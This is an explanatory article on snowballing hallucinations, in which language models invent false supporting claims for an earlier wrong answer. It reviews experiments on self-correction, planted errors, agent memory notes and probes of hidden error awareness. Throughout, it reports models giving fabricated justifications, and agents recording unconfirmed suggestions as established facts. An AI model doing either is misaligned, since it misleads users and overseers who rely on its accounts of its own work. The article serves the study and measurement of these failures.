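# Snowballing hallucinations: how language models keep to their own earlier errors

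## What it means for a language model to build on its own error

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots run on language models, as do systems that write software or carry out research tasks for hours with little supervision. All language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. After a hallucination, a model may snowball, producing more text that rests on the falsehood and sometimes inventing further false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues named this pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), after finding that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often reject those supporting claims when asked about them separately.

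### How a model's own words become its input

A model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word or a syllable. Given n tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) write as p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ) in *Overthinking the Truth*. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and computes again. The user's question, a pasted document and the sentence the model just finished all enter the calculation in the same way, apart from the markers that a chat system places at the start of each turn. Together they make up the *context*, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next words. Ordinary generation never removes a token, so a later sentence may contradict an earlier one but can't delete it.

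A language model is usually right to stay consistent with the text so far. Developers train it to give high probability to the token that actually came next in a large body of human writing, where each sentence mostly agrees with the one before. For example, a function that takes a list in line 3 of a program still takes a list in line 40. Halawi and colleagues call the general ability context-following, and it can let a model pick up a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Programs that act over many steps also depend on it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEEPER* that such a program has to keep recording that it completed an earlier step, because its current observations may no longer show it.

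A language model tends to continue a text in the most natural way, which does damage once the context contains a false statement. The first such statement is the *initial error*. After "No, that number is not prime", the natural continuation is a factorisation, and if the number is prime, any factorisation will be false. A retraction would be better, but models have seen few of them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in five datasets commonly used to turn a raw model into an assistant, and the median example contained none. A *snowballed claim* is a false claim that the model makes in support of an earlier error and rejects when asked about it separately.

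Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace initial errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of its training text, but some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be inferred. The paper proves a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match real frequencies, so it doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Post-training, the later stage in which developers refine the model, could teach it to abstain. But most tests used to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right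 scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that each question include a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1−t) points, or 9 points at a threshold of 90%.

### Where the error can sit

The nearest error a language model can build on is one in the answer it is still writing. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models, an open family in several sizes, write long factual answers and checked each claim. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model compared and 1.71 times in the largest. Larger models still made fewer errors, despite the paper's title, but their errors were more clustered. From the smallest model to the largest, the chance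 of an unsupported claim fell from 0.74 to 0.29 after a supported claim, and the ratios imply that it fell from about 0.80 to about 0.50 after an unsupported one. Some clustering would appear even without snowballing, because a model that is weak on one part of a topic will get several neighbouring claims wrong. Chakrabarti reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by limiting the comparison to answers that contain both kinds of claim.

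An error can also occur in a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. *Reasoning models* are trained to write long traces. A mistake in the third step of a calculation becomes an input to the fourth, often in text the user never reads.

In a conversation, an error may come from an earlier turn. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real exchange in which a user asked for code built on UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and some turns later asked for t-SNE, a rival method. With its earlier answer in the context, the model carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new program. Without that answer, it wrote correct code. A user can also remove the earlier answer from the context by opening a *fresh session*, a new conversation with the same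 model that contains none of the earlier text.

The farthest place an error can reach is a *stored note*: text that an *agent* saves and reads again later, such as a summary, a rule or a finding. An agent is a language model run in a loop that acts through tools and reads the results. Its work soon outgrows the context, so it relies on notes and on *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. In the design that Choi and colleagues study, the agent rewrites its memory at every step from the current task, the previous memory, the last action and the newest observation. A false claim in one memory can therefore carry over into the next, and ten successive versions may contain the same claim only because it was copied from the first. Choi and colleagues document a false claim that persisted although later observations contradicted it, but only in a single run. Starting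 a fresh session does not help if the agent begins by loading the note.

Suppose an agent is comparing two ways of training a classifier, and after one run it saves the note "method A beats method B by 3 points". The test set had leaked into the training data, so the scores partly measure memorisation, and one run could not show whether a 3-point lead was luck. The agent uses the note to plan its next ten experiments, all refinements of method A. The *raw record*, the unsummarised log of what the agent did and what its tools returned, still lists the data files, and anyone who compared them would find the overlap, but the note omits them. If the ten experiments use the same test set, their results may well favour method A again, and an agent that summarised their logs would reach the same false finding. This is *error reproduction*, in which a stored error shapes later actions and an agent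 infers the same error again from the records of those actions.

A note could plausibly lose its caveats. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of the long-term memory of two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. These were suggestions made in conversation, not experimental results, but "A may be better, after one run" could become "A beats B" in the same way.

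### Why an error goes uncorrected

The agent might reread its note and leave it unchanged for any of four reasons, and a repair that works for one can be useless for another.

| Explanation | What a test should find | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| *Ignorance*: the model cannot tell that the statement is false | It accepts the statement in a fresh session too, and when a user makes it | Outside information: a calculation, a source, a rerun, a stronger model |
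| *Commitment*: the model could recognise the statement as false, but keeps to it because it is already in the context | It rejects the statement in a fresh session, or when the same words stand in the user's turn | Taking the statement out of the context; prompting or training the model to recheck |
| Silence: the model registers the error and does not report it | Its internal activations separate right from wrong where its text does not, or its final answer comes out right although the written steps stay wrong | Measuring the activations and sending suspect output to an outside check |
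| Copying: the model reproduces whatever the context contains | The error returns in similar form even if someone else wrote it and even if the context labels it wrong | Keeping the text out of the context |

In the invented case, ignorance is the most likely of the four. A score from a leaked test set looks like any other score, so even a careful rereading of the note would not reveal the leak, but comparing the files would. Ignorance may also be common outside invented cases. Tsui took *natural errors*, which models had made without intervention, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could have missed the rest through ignorance or for some other reason that the test does not detect, and Tsui does not settle which. Most experiments therefore use *planted errors*, which the experimenters insert and can make so simple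 that ignorance cannot explain why a model misses them.

Tsui's simplest planted error is "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1. When the sentence was in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without correcting it. When the same sentence was in the user's turn, the model objected and explained the addition. The model could clearly do the sum, so its failure to correct itself was commitment rather than ignorance. Tsui measures this with the *self-correction blind spot*, the proportional loss in correction when an error is in the model's own turn instead of the user's. Something similar can happen with stored notes. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had come to link the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new problem, the agent doubled and got 122, noted that the correct answer was 61, but still answered 122. This is a single case study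 produced for illustration, but ignorance can't explain the error, since the agent had stated the correct answer.

It is harder to establish that a model stays silent about an error it has registered, because this requires looking inside the model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, trained to predict whether a reasoning trace would end in a wrong answer. For one small model, the probe ranked a wrong trace as more suspect than a right one about 95% of the time. The models' stated confidence hardly differed: 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Probe results varied across the nine models, from 0.67 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The paper describes the models as concealing what they know, which is a stronger claim than the data support.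 The probe's success does not show that a model can use the pattern the probe finds, and the researchers' own attempts to use it mostly failed. Asking for a revision after every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only when the answer really was wrong raised it by 1. For now, the signal is useful for deciding which outputs someone should check.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted slips such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the traces of reasoning models. On school-level word problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the slip in the trace. When the models made the errors themselves, the right answer followed a wrong trace on at most 1.9% of all questions. For the model with the highest rate, that was about one in nine of its wrong traces. A test that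 relies on planted slips alone would overstate how well these models recover.

Copying is the best-understood mechanism. *Attention heads* let a model draw on earlier tokens, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one type that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "The cat sat on the mat" appears in the context, the head makes "sat" more likely after the next "The cat". According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), other heads copy meaning instead of exact words, so an error might return in a paraphrase. Halawi and colleagues linked copying heads to false answers. When they gave models up to 40 examples with systematically swapped labels, the models chose the swapped label more often as the number of examples grew, whereas confusion alone would have produced random mistakes. Removing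 five heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the gap in accuracy between prompts with true examples and prompts with false ones, and it barely reduced accuracy when the examples were true.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for reasoning models. The researchers placed wrong draft solutions to hard problems in the context and told 11 models to verify each draft before solving the problem afresh. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%. In most of the tests, labelling the draft as incorrect did not restore performance. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new attempts were structurally closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. Rewriting or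 filtering the drafts helped, as did extra training to start over after rejecting one, but neither fully restored performance.

Copying and commitment overlap, since copying is one way a model could come to keep to its own statement. They differ in whether authorship matters. A model that merely copied would repeat "1 + 1 = 3" from the user's turn as readily as from its own, and Tsui's models did not. However, *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions from a user and wrong answers in the model's earlier turns both make its next answer worse, even when the model would not produce such errors itself. A tester therefore has to vary who wrote the error as well as whether it is there. For the agent with its 3-point note, the tester would show the same model the same sentence as a colleague's claim, once with the raw record and once without. If the model finds the leak only when it sees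 the record, the note left out information it needed. If it finds the leak in a colleague's claim but overlooks it in its own note with the same record available, the fault is commitment, and giving it more information will not be enough.

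## Testing whether a model rejects its own false claim when asked separately

To check whether ignorance explains a false claim, a tester can take the claim out of the model's answer and put it to the same model in a fresh session. Zhang and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. It has four steps, shown here with one of GPT-4's answers:

1. Ask a question to which a wrong answer needs a specific false claim as support. Asked whether 10733 is a prime number, GPT-4 answered no and explained that it factors into 3 × 3577.
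2. Extract the supporting claim, which here is that 10733 is divisible by 3.
3. Put the claim to the same model in a fresh session as a plain question, without mentioning where it came from. Asked whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 answered no.
4. Do this for every wrong answer, and divide the number of rejected claims by the number of wrong answers.

Only the claims that the model rejects in step 3 count as snowballed.

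The paper's two best-known examples are easy to check by hand. The first is the false factorization of the prime 10733 as 3 × 3577. That product is 10731, and 10733 is not a multiple of 3 because its digits add up to 14. In the second, GPT-4 factored the prime 9677 as 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and no multiple of 745 ends in 7. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it is not.

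### The original experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Each question in the prime set asks whether a number is prime, and the numbers are random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes. The senator questions ask whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. The researchers removed every pair for which such a senator existed, so the right answer is always no. Each question in the flight set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, which it never does. Because each set has only one right answer, every wrong answer should come with a factorisation, a named senator or a nonexistent flight that can be checked.

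For the prime and senator sets, the researchers used ChatGPT to extract the factors or the name from each wrong answer. They checked 30 extractions from each set by hand and found no mistakes. They extracted the flights themselves. For a flight question, they repeated the full list of flights in the fresh session, since no model could judge the claim without it. For a senator, they asked about the state and the college separately. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. In the fresh session, it confirmed the state but said he attended Bowdoin.

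The researchers ran ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023. ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6%, and both models justified every wrong answer. When asked separately, ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. The version Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and a March 2024 rerun of the two OpenAI models. Each cell below gives the number of false claims rejected out of the number of wrong answers.

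| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, spring 2023 | 396 of 410 | 125 of 339 | 98 of 153 | 67.37% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 417 of 442 | 346 of 374 | 323 of 435 | 87.03% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 474 of 487 | 215 of 248 | 257 of 265 | 93.67% |
| ChatGPT, March 2024 | 464 of 485 | 470 of 473 | 363 of 471 | 90.70% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 356 of 381 | 478 of 494 | 237 of 263 | 93.40% |

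The averages weight each set equally and hide a wide spread. In 2023 ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factors, so on primes, most of its false claims may come from not knowing the answer. Two of ChatGPT's senator figures also contain errors. The paper lists 98 of 153 as 68.6%, but it is 64.1%, and if the count is right, the headline 67% should be about 66%. For 2024, the paper gives 371 wrong answers in one place and 471 in another. Neither error changes the overall result that these models usually rejected the claims they had just used to support an answer.

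### Why the questions draw out a wrong answer

GPT-4 began 95.67% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% of its answers that way. In the rest, the models often committed to a verdict within a few tokens, with an opening such as "There is no record of". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from people, who commonly give the verdict before the reasons. A model that answers this way has to reach its verdict in the computation for a single token, and it writes the rest of the answer with that verdict in its context.

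For some problems, that one computation is not enough. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number that can build on one another does not grow with the problem. William Merrill, who co-wrote the paper, and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can, in a single step, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input becomes. Deciding whether a route connects two cities is at least as hard as every problem in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory. If a transformer could do it in one step for maps of every size, L and TC⁰ would be the same class, and most complexity theorists doubt that they are. The argument is weaker for primes. A one-step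 method would imply a primality test that needs almost no working memory, which would be surprising, but nobody has ruled it out. There is no such theorem for senators, only the expectation that a model cannot search through a state's senators and their colleges within one token.

The theorem is also about what happens as problems grow, and the flight questions are small. All 500 use the same map with the city names shuffled. The paper's example asks whether a traveller can get from city B to city E. The only flight into E leaves from H, the only flight into H leaves from N, and no flight lands at N, so the answer is no after three lookups. GPT-4 answered yes and gave a route that included a flight from K to G, although no listed flight leaves K. The theorem implies that some map must be too large for a given model to handle in one step, but it could not have predicted the experiment's finding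 that 14 cities were already too many for GPT-4.

Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit, because each new token brings another full pass through the layers, but a prompt can prevent this by asking for the answer first. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, reused the three sets on 14 models, the newest of them from the Llama 3 family, with prompts such as "First, respond with yes or no. If no, then provide its factorization." GPT-4 gave the wrong answer 86% of the time and the larger Llama 3 model 87%. RedPajama 3B, a small open model that did worse than GPT-4 on most of the benchmark's other tasks, had the lowest error rate, 39%. All the questions in a set have the same right answer, so a weak model can score well if it habitually gives that answer. *HALoGEN* did not ask the models about their false claims separately, so its results cover only the first half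 of the test. To find where the Llama models' senator errors came from, Ravichander and colleagues checked a large public collection of web text that may resemble the models' training data, and it usually contained the senator's correct college. The models may therefore have seen the right fact and still written a wrong one.

### Attempts to prevent the errors

Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the reasoning came before the verdict, cut GPT-4's wrong answers on the 1,500 questions from 1,251 to 58 and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. Of GPT-4's remaining errors, 55 (95%) still contained a snowballed claim, a higher share than before. But the share of all GPT-4's answers that contained snowballed claims fell from 72% to under 4%.

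The remaining cases show that errors can snowball within a chain of reasoning too. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when only two did, and in the next step it used the invented flight in its route. In a separate session, it recognized that this flight did not exist.

The step-by-step prompt did not lower the overall error rate of LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which stayed at 67%. The model made fewer errors on flights and senators, but its errors on primes rose from 248 to 367. The prompt also helped the OpenAI models less on harder questions. Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator from Princeton. With the prompt, ChatGPT still got 60% of these questions wrong and GPT-4 57%. When asked separately, they rejected 67% and 78%, respectively, of the false claims behind those errors. The models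 had gone back to committing to an answer early. Anyone who reuses the questions should recompute the answers first, because the printed example for the prime set includes 2171, which is 13 × 167, even though the set should contain only primes.

A prompt also helps only while the model follows it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on 500 of these primes and 500 composite numbers. In March 2023, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, accuracy was 51.0% without the request and 51.1% with it, because the newer version ignored it. Its answers averaged 3.9 characters, against 638.3 in March. The March version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, wrote "No" first and then sometimes reasoned correctly to the conclusion that 17077 is prime. Its answer still counted as wrong, but its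 explanation was right, so a wrong first word does not always lead to a false justification.

Changing how the program picks tokens made little difference overall. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice. At 0, as in the main experiment, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher settings let less probable ones through. GPT-4's error rate was 83.4% at temperature 0, 82.5% at 0.6 and 81.7% at 0.9, and at the higher settings it still rejected about 85% of its false claims when asked about them separately. Beam search seemed more likely to help, because it keeps several candidate texts and chooses the one that is most probable as a whole, so an answer that started with the right word could overtake one that started with the wrong one. OpenAI's interface did not offer it, so the researchers tried it only on LLaMA-2-70B-chat, with ten candidates. Errors on primes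 fell from 248 to 176 and errors on senators rose from 265 to 365, but the total was 1,000 of 1,500 both with and without beam search.

### Could a model pass by denying everything?

A model that answered "no" to every question in a fresh session would reject all of its false claims and score 100% without knowing anything about factors, flights or senators. In the prime set, "no" is always the right reply because every factor that a model proposes is false. "No" is also right in the flight example that the paper prints, where the check is about a flight missing from the list. Only the senator checks include questions where "yes" is right, such as whether Hale represented New Hampshire, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models got those right. The ICML version covers more models than the preprint but still has no control with true claims.

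The results from spring 2023 rule out a fixed preference for "no" as the reason models rejected their own false claims when asked separately. ChatGPT accepted its own false factors in 214 of 339 cases, and GPT-4 agreed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth, which he had not. Every wrong answer in the flight and senator sets was also a "yes", so a model that always preferred "no" would have answered those questions correctly and made no false claims to check. The experiment cannot exclude the possibility that a model leans towards "yes" on one kind of question and "no" on the other.

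The prime set lacks even this protection, because "no" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the correct answer to the check. A model that drifted towards "no" would get more primes wrong and also reject more of its own factors. Between 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT's errors on primes rose from 339 to 473, and the share of factors it rejected rose from 37% to 99%. It may have become better at division, but the drift alone would produce the same numbers.

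A 2023 debate about GPT-4 showed how badly a test can mislead when every item has the same right answer. The first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues tested only primes, and GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. With composite numbers added, the June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reported a similar test with 500 harder composites, each a product of two primes above 30. The March version called nearly all of them prime. The newsletter concluded that both versions mostly guessed and that only their usual guess had changed. Chen and colleagues had drawn their composites from all those in the range, including easy ones such as 16450,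 and the March version scored 84% on their mixed set. Control items therefore have to be as hard as the items they are compared with, or the model can get them right by looking at the last digit.

The remedy in the separate-session test is to pair each false claim with a true one of the same form. If the model claimed that 10733 is 3 × 3577, which is actually 10731, the tester asks in one fresh session whether 10733 is divisible by 3 and in another whether 10731 is. A flight that isn't on the list is paired with one that is, and the college the model wrongly gave for Hale is paired with Bowdoin. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (2024) uses the same design to measure how far models lean towards answering "False", with each item yielding one prompt whose correct answer is "True" and one whose correct answer is "False".

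The two rejection rates then give an estimate of what the model knows. Let F be the share of false claims it rejects and T the share of true claims it rejects. Assume that the model knows the answer for a share k of the claims, and that for the rest it says "no" with probability b, whatever the truth. Then

F = k + (1 − k)b and T = (1 − k)b, so F − T = k.

A model that denies everything has F = 1 and T = 1, so k = 0. A model that rejects 87% of its false claims and 5% of the matching true ones would recognize roughly 82% of the false claims as false. If it rejected 80% of the true ones, that share would fall to roughly 7%, even though it still rejected 87% of the false ones. The formula assumes that true and false claims are equally hard and that the model has the same bias toward yes or no on both, so the pairs have to match. A second check, which takes less work, is to reverse the wording.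 If the tester asks whether 10733 leaves a remainder when divided by 3, the right answer becomes "yes".

The direction of the bias differs between models, so the same correction won't work for all of them. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate 15 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones, while Google's small model Gemma 3 4B had an error rate 22 points higher on false claims. If they behaved the same way here, a test with only false claims would overstate Haiku's knowledge and understate Gemma's.

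Testing the model on a balance of true and false claims shows whether it can tell them apart, but not why it made the false claim. The fresh session removes the earlier "No", but it also narrows the task to a single claim and turns a statement into a question. A model might easily judge whether 3 divides 10733 when asked, yet never make that judgement while writing an explanation, whatever its first word was. The step-by-step result is evidence that the early verdict matters, but the step-by-step prompt also gives the model more computation. Tsui's blind-spot measure separates these causes better because it changes only whether the error appears in the model's turn or the user's.

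### Running the test on newer models

A reasoning model doesn't have to reach its verdict in a single step. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached 96% accuracy on graph-connectivity problems from an existing benchmark. Two models that don't write a reasoning trace scored lower, with 79% for DeepSeek V3, which R1 was built from, and 75% for GPT-4o. Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best ones reliably follow five or six lookups in a row this way, and the flight example above takes three. The original questions are probably too easy to draw many errors from current models. Nobody appears to have published the full test on a reasoning model, which involves extracting a claim from a wrong answer and asking the model about it in a fresh session. How often such models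 make claims that they would reject is therefore unknown.

Reasoning models still invent supporting facts. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a network can be coloured with a few colours so that no two linked points match. DeepSeek R1's trace sometimes included a link that the prompt did not list, which could lead it to conclude that no colouring was possible. GPT-4 gave its verdict first and then made up a flight to support it, whereas R1 made up the link first and drew a wrong verdict from it. By the definition used here, the link is therefore an initial error and not a snowballed claim. A tester can still ask the model about it in a fresh session in the same way, along with the list of real links.

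To get wrong answers from a current model, the tester can make the problems larger or switch off the reasoning trace where the developer allows it. Some developers hide the trace, so for o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, the colouring study could look for invented links only in the explanation given with the final answer. A separate-session test would have the same limit. Both sessions also need the same allowance for reasoning. If the model answers the original question in one word but reasons at length about the extracted claim, it may reject the claim only because it used more computation the second time. Testing whether a reasoning model recovers from an error within its own trace is a different measurement, because the earlier text stays in the context.

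Sampling several answers and treating disagreement among them as a warning does not replace the fresh session, because it is less likely to flag claims that follow an error, and those are the claims the fresh session is meant to check. Chakrabarti measured disagreement with semantic entropy, which is high when the sampled answers differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, the score was 28% to 34% lower for an unsupported claim that directly followed another than for the first one in a run. The follow-up claims were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

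## Telling commitment from ignorance by changing who made the error

Self-Correction Bench (Tsui, July 2025, since revised) tests whether a model corrects an error more often when the error appears in the user's turn than in its own. It keeps the whole task in place, whereas the separate-session test extracts a single claim. In one condition, the user's turn contains a question and the model's turn opens with a wrong answer, as if the model had just written it. The model continues from there. In the other condition, the user's turn contains both the question and the same wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer in each condition. If it does so only when the error comes from the user, that suggests commitment rather than ignorance.

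### The ratio and what it hides

The self-correction blind spot compares the two accuracies:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose a model gets 28 of 100 questions right when the error is in its own turn and 80 of 100 when it is in the user's. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 0.65. A model that scores 2.8% and 8% in the same two conditions also has a blind spot of 0.65, but it fails 92% of the questions even when the error is in the user's turn. Commitment explains most of the first model's failures but few of the second's.

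Measured results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, show the same problem. On school-level word problems, it reached the right answer in 1.9% of cases when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% when it was in the user's. On a harder set, the figures were 2.0% and 18.1%. The blind spots are similar, at 97% and 89%, but on the harder set the model failed more than 80% of the time even when the error was in the user's turn. A tester should therefore report both accuracies next to the ratio. When a model never succeeds with the error in the user's turn, the ratio is undefined and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0, so a model that can't solve any of the problems is scored as having no blind spot.

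### Results with planted errors

Tsui built three sets of questions. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") pairs trivial tasks, such as naming the letter after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. For GSM8K-SC, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put one mistake into the worked solution of each school maths problem and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC uses solutions containing real errors made by a language model. The tested model did not make these errors, so they still count as planted.

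The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models that write no reasoning trace. In the last column, the error is in the model's own turn, and Tsui added the word "Wait" after it.

| Set | Questions | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's turn | Model's turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

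The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and sets, but it varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning trace switched off recovered from 0.4%, or one question. The blind spot also averaged 62.8% across four models on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic.

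The test requires the tester to write the opening of the model's turn, which most developers of closed models do not allow. Anthropic allowed it for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had an average blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had one of 41.4%. Sonnet did worst on the easiest questions, recovering from 99.7% of the trivial errors when a user made them but from 42.7% when they were in its own turn. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

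The two conditions differ in more than authorship. A user who submits a question with an answer attached seems to want a verdict on the answer, and the model has to reply. When the model's own turn already contains "The answer is 3.", the natural next step is to end the turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and claims only that the role matters. Other evidence suggests that authorship matters too. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model.

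### Why a model corrects the user more readily than itself

Tsui's main explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data contain few words such as "Wait" and "But". In all five datasets, 95% of examples contain at most one such word, whereas the median example contains 30 in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. These counts probably exaggerate the contrast, because traces are much longer than ordinary answers and "But" does not always introduce a correction. The models' answers fit the explanation, since on GSM8K-SC they used nearly three times as many of these words when the error was in the user's turn as when it was in their own.

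A more direct test is to change the training. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them about subjects other than maths. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 90% to about 22%. Accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K-SC. A small part of the improvement in the ratio is spurious, because its denominator shrank: accuracy on trivial errors in the user's turn fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. With the original denominator, the blind spot on the trivial questions would be 22% after training, not the reported 9%.

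Adding the word "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, and on the trivial questions it raised accuracy above the level for errors in the user's turn. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the maths sets. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy over the three sets, rising to 79.3% after "Wait". With the trace switched on, it averaged 89.4%. So most of the ability to recover was already there before "Wait" was added.

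However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that abandoned whatever came before "Wait" would do well on it. The benchmark does not measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer. Using "Wait" as a remedy, and not just as a diagnosis, would also require testing it on correct answers.

Tsui also studied the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both conditions and averaged the difference, h(model's turn) − h(user's turn). This average is the direction in which the activations shift when the error moves from the user's turn to the model's. Subtracting a multiple of it at that one token pushes the model towards the state it would be in if the user had made the error.

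Subtracting three times the direction partly worked in Llama, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the errors were in the user's turn. A random direction of the same length left accuracy at 1.9%. The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone, yet it also raised Llama's accuracy on the other two sets. At five times the direction, Llama got worse on the trivial questions and sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn, as though its own text were a message to answer. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way, which a repair aimed only at how the model represents the speaker would miss.

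### Natural errors are harder to catch

All these figures come from errors that the tested model did not make. The ratio is useless for natural errors because the experimenters collect answers in which the model went wrong and did not recover. Its accuracy in its own turn is therefore zero by construction, and the blind spot comes out at 100% if the model catches even one error from the user's turn. The only useful measure left is the catch rate for errors shown as the user's. In Tsui's tests, this rate was 4.3% to 10.8% across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the averages for the planted errors in the table above were 62% to 91%.

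Tsui treats the rates for natural errors as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. The rates are low and uncertain. For Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions, the rate was 5.3%, plus or minus 5.1 points, based on 76 errors. The rate in mathematics was low partly because the errors included olympiad problems, and without those it rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Some errors may also have been caught by luck, because Tsui scores the final answer, and a model that ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem again would sometimes get it right.

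Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, show that a model can learn to flag planted errors and still miss most natural ones. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps with a wrong step, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors, which the same base models had made after training only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 version flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the version of Google's Gemma 3 flagged 83% and 20%.

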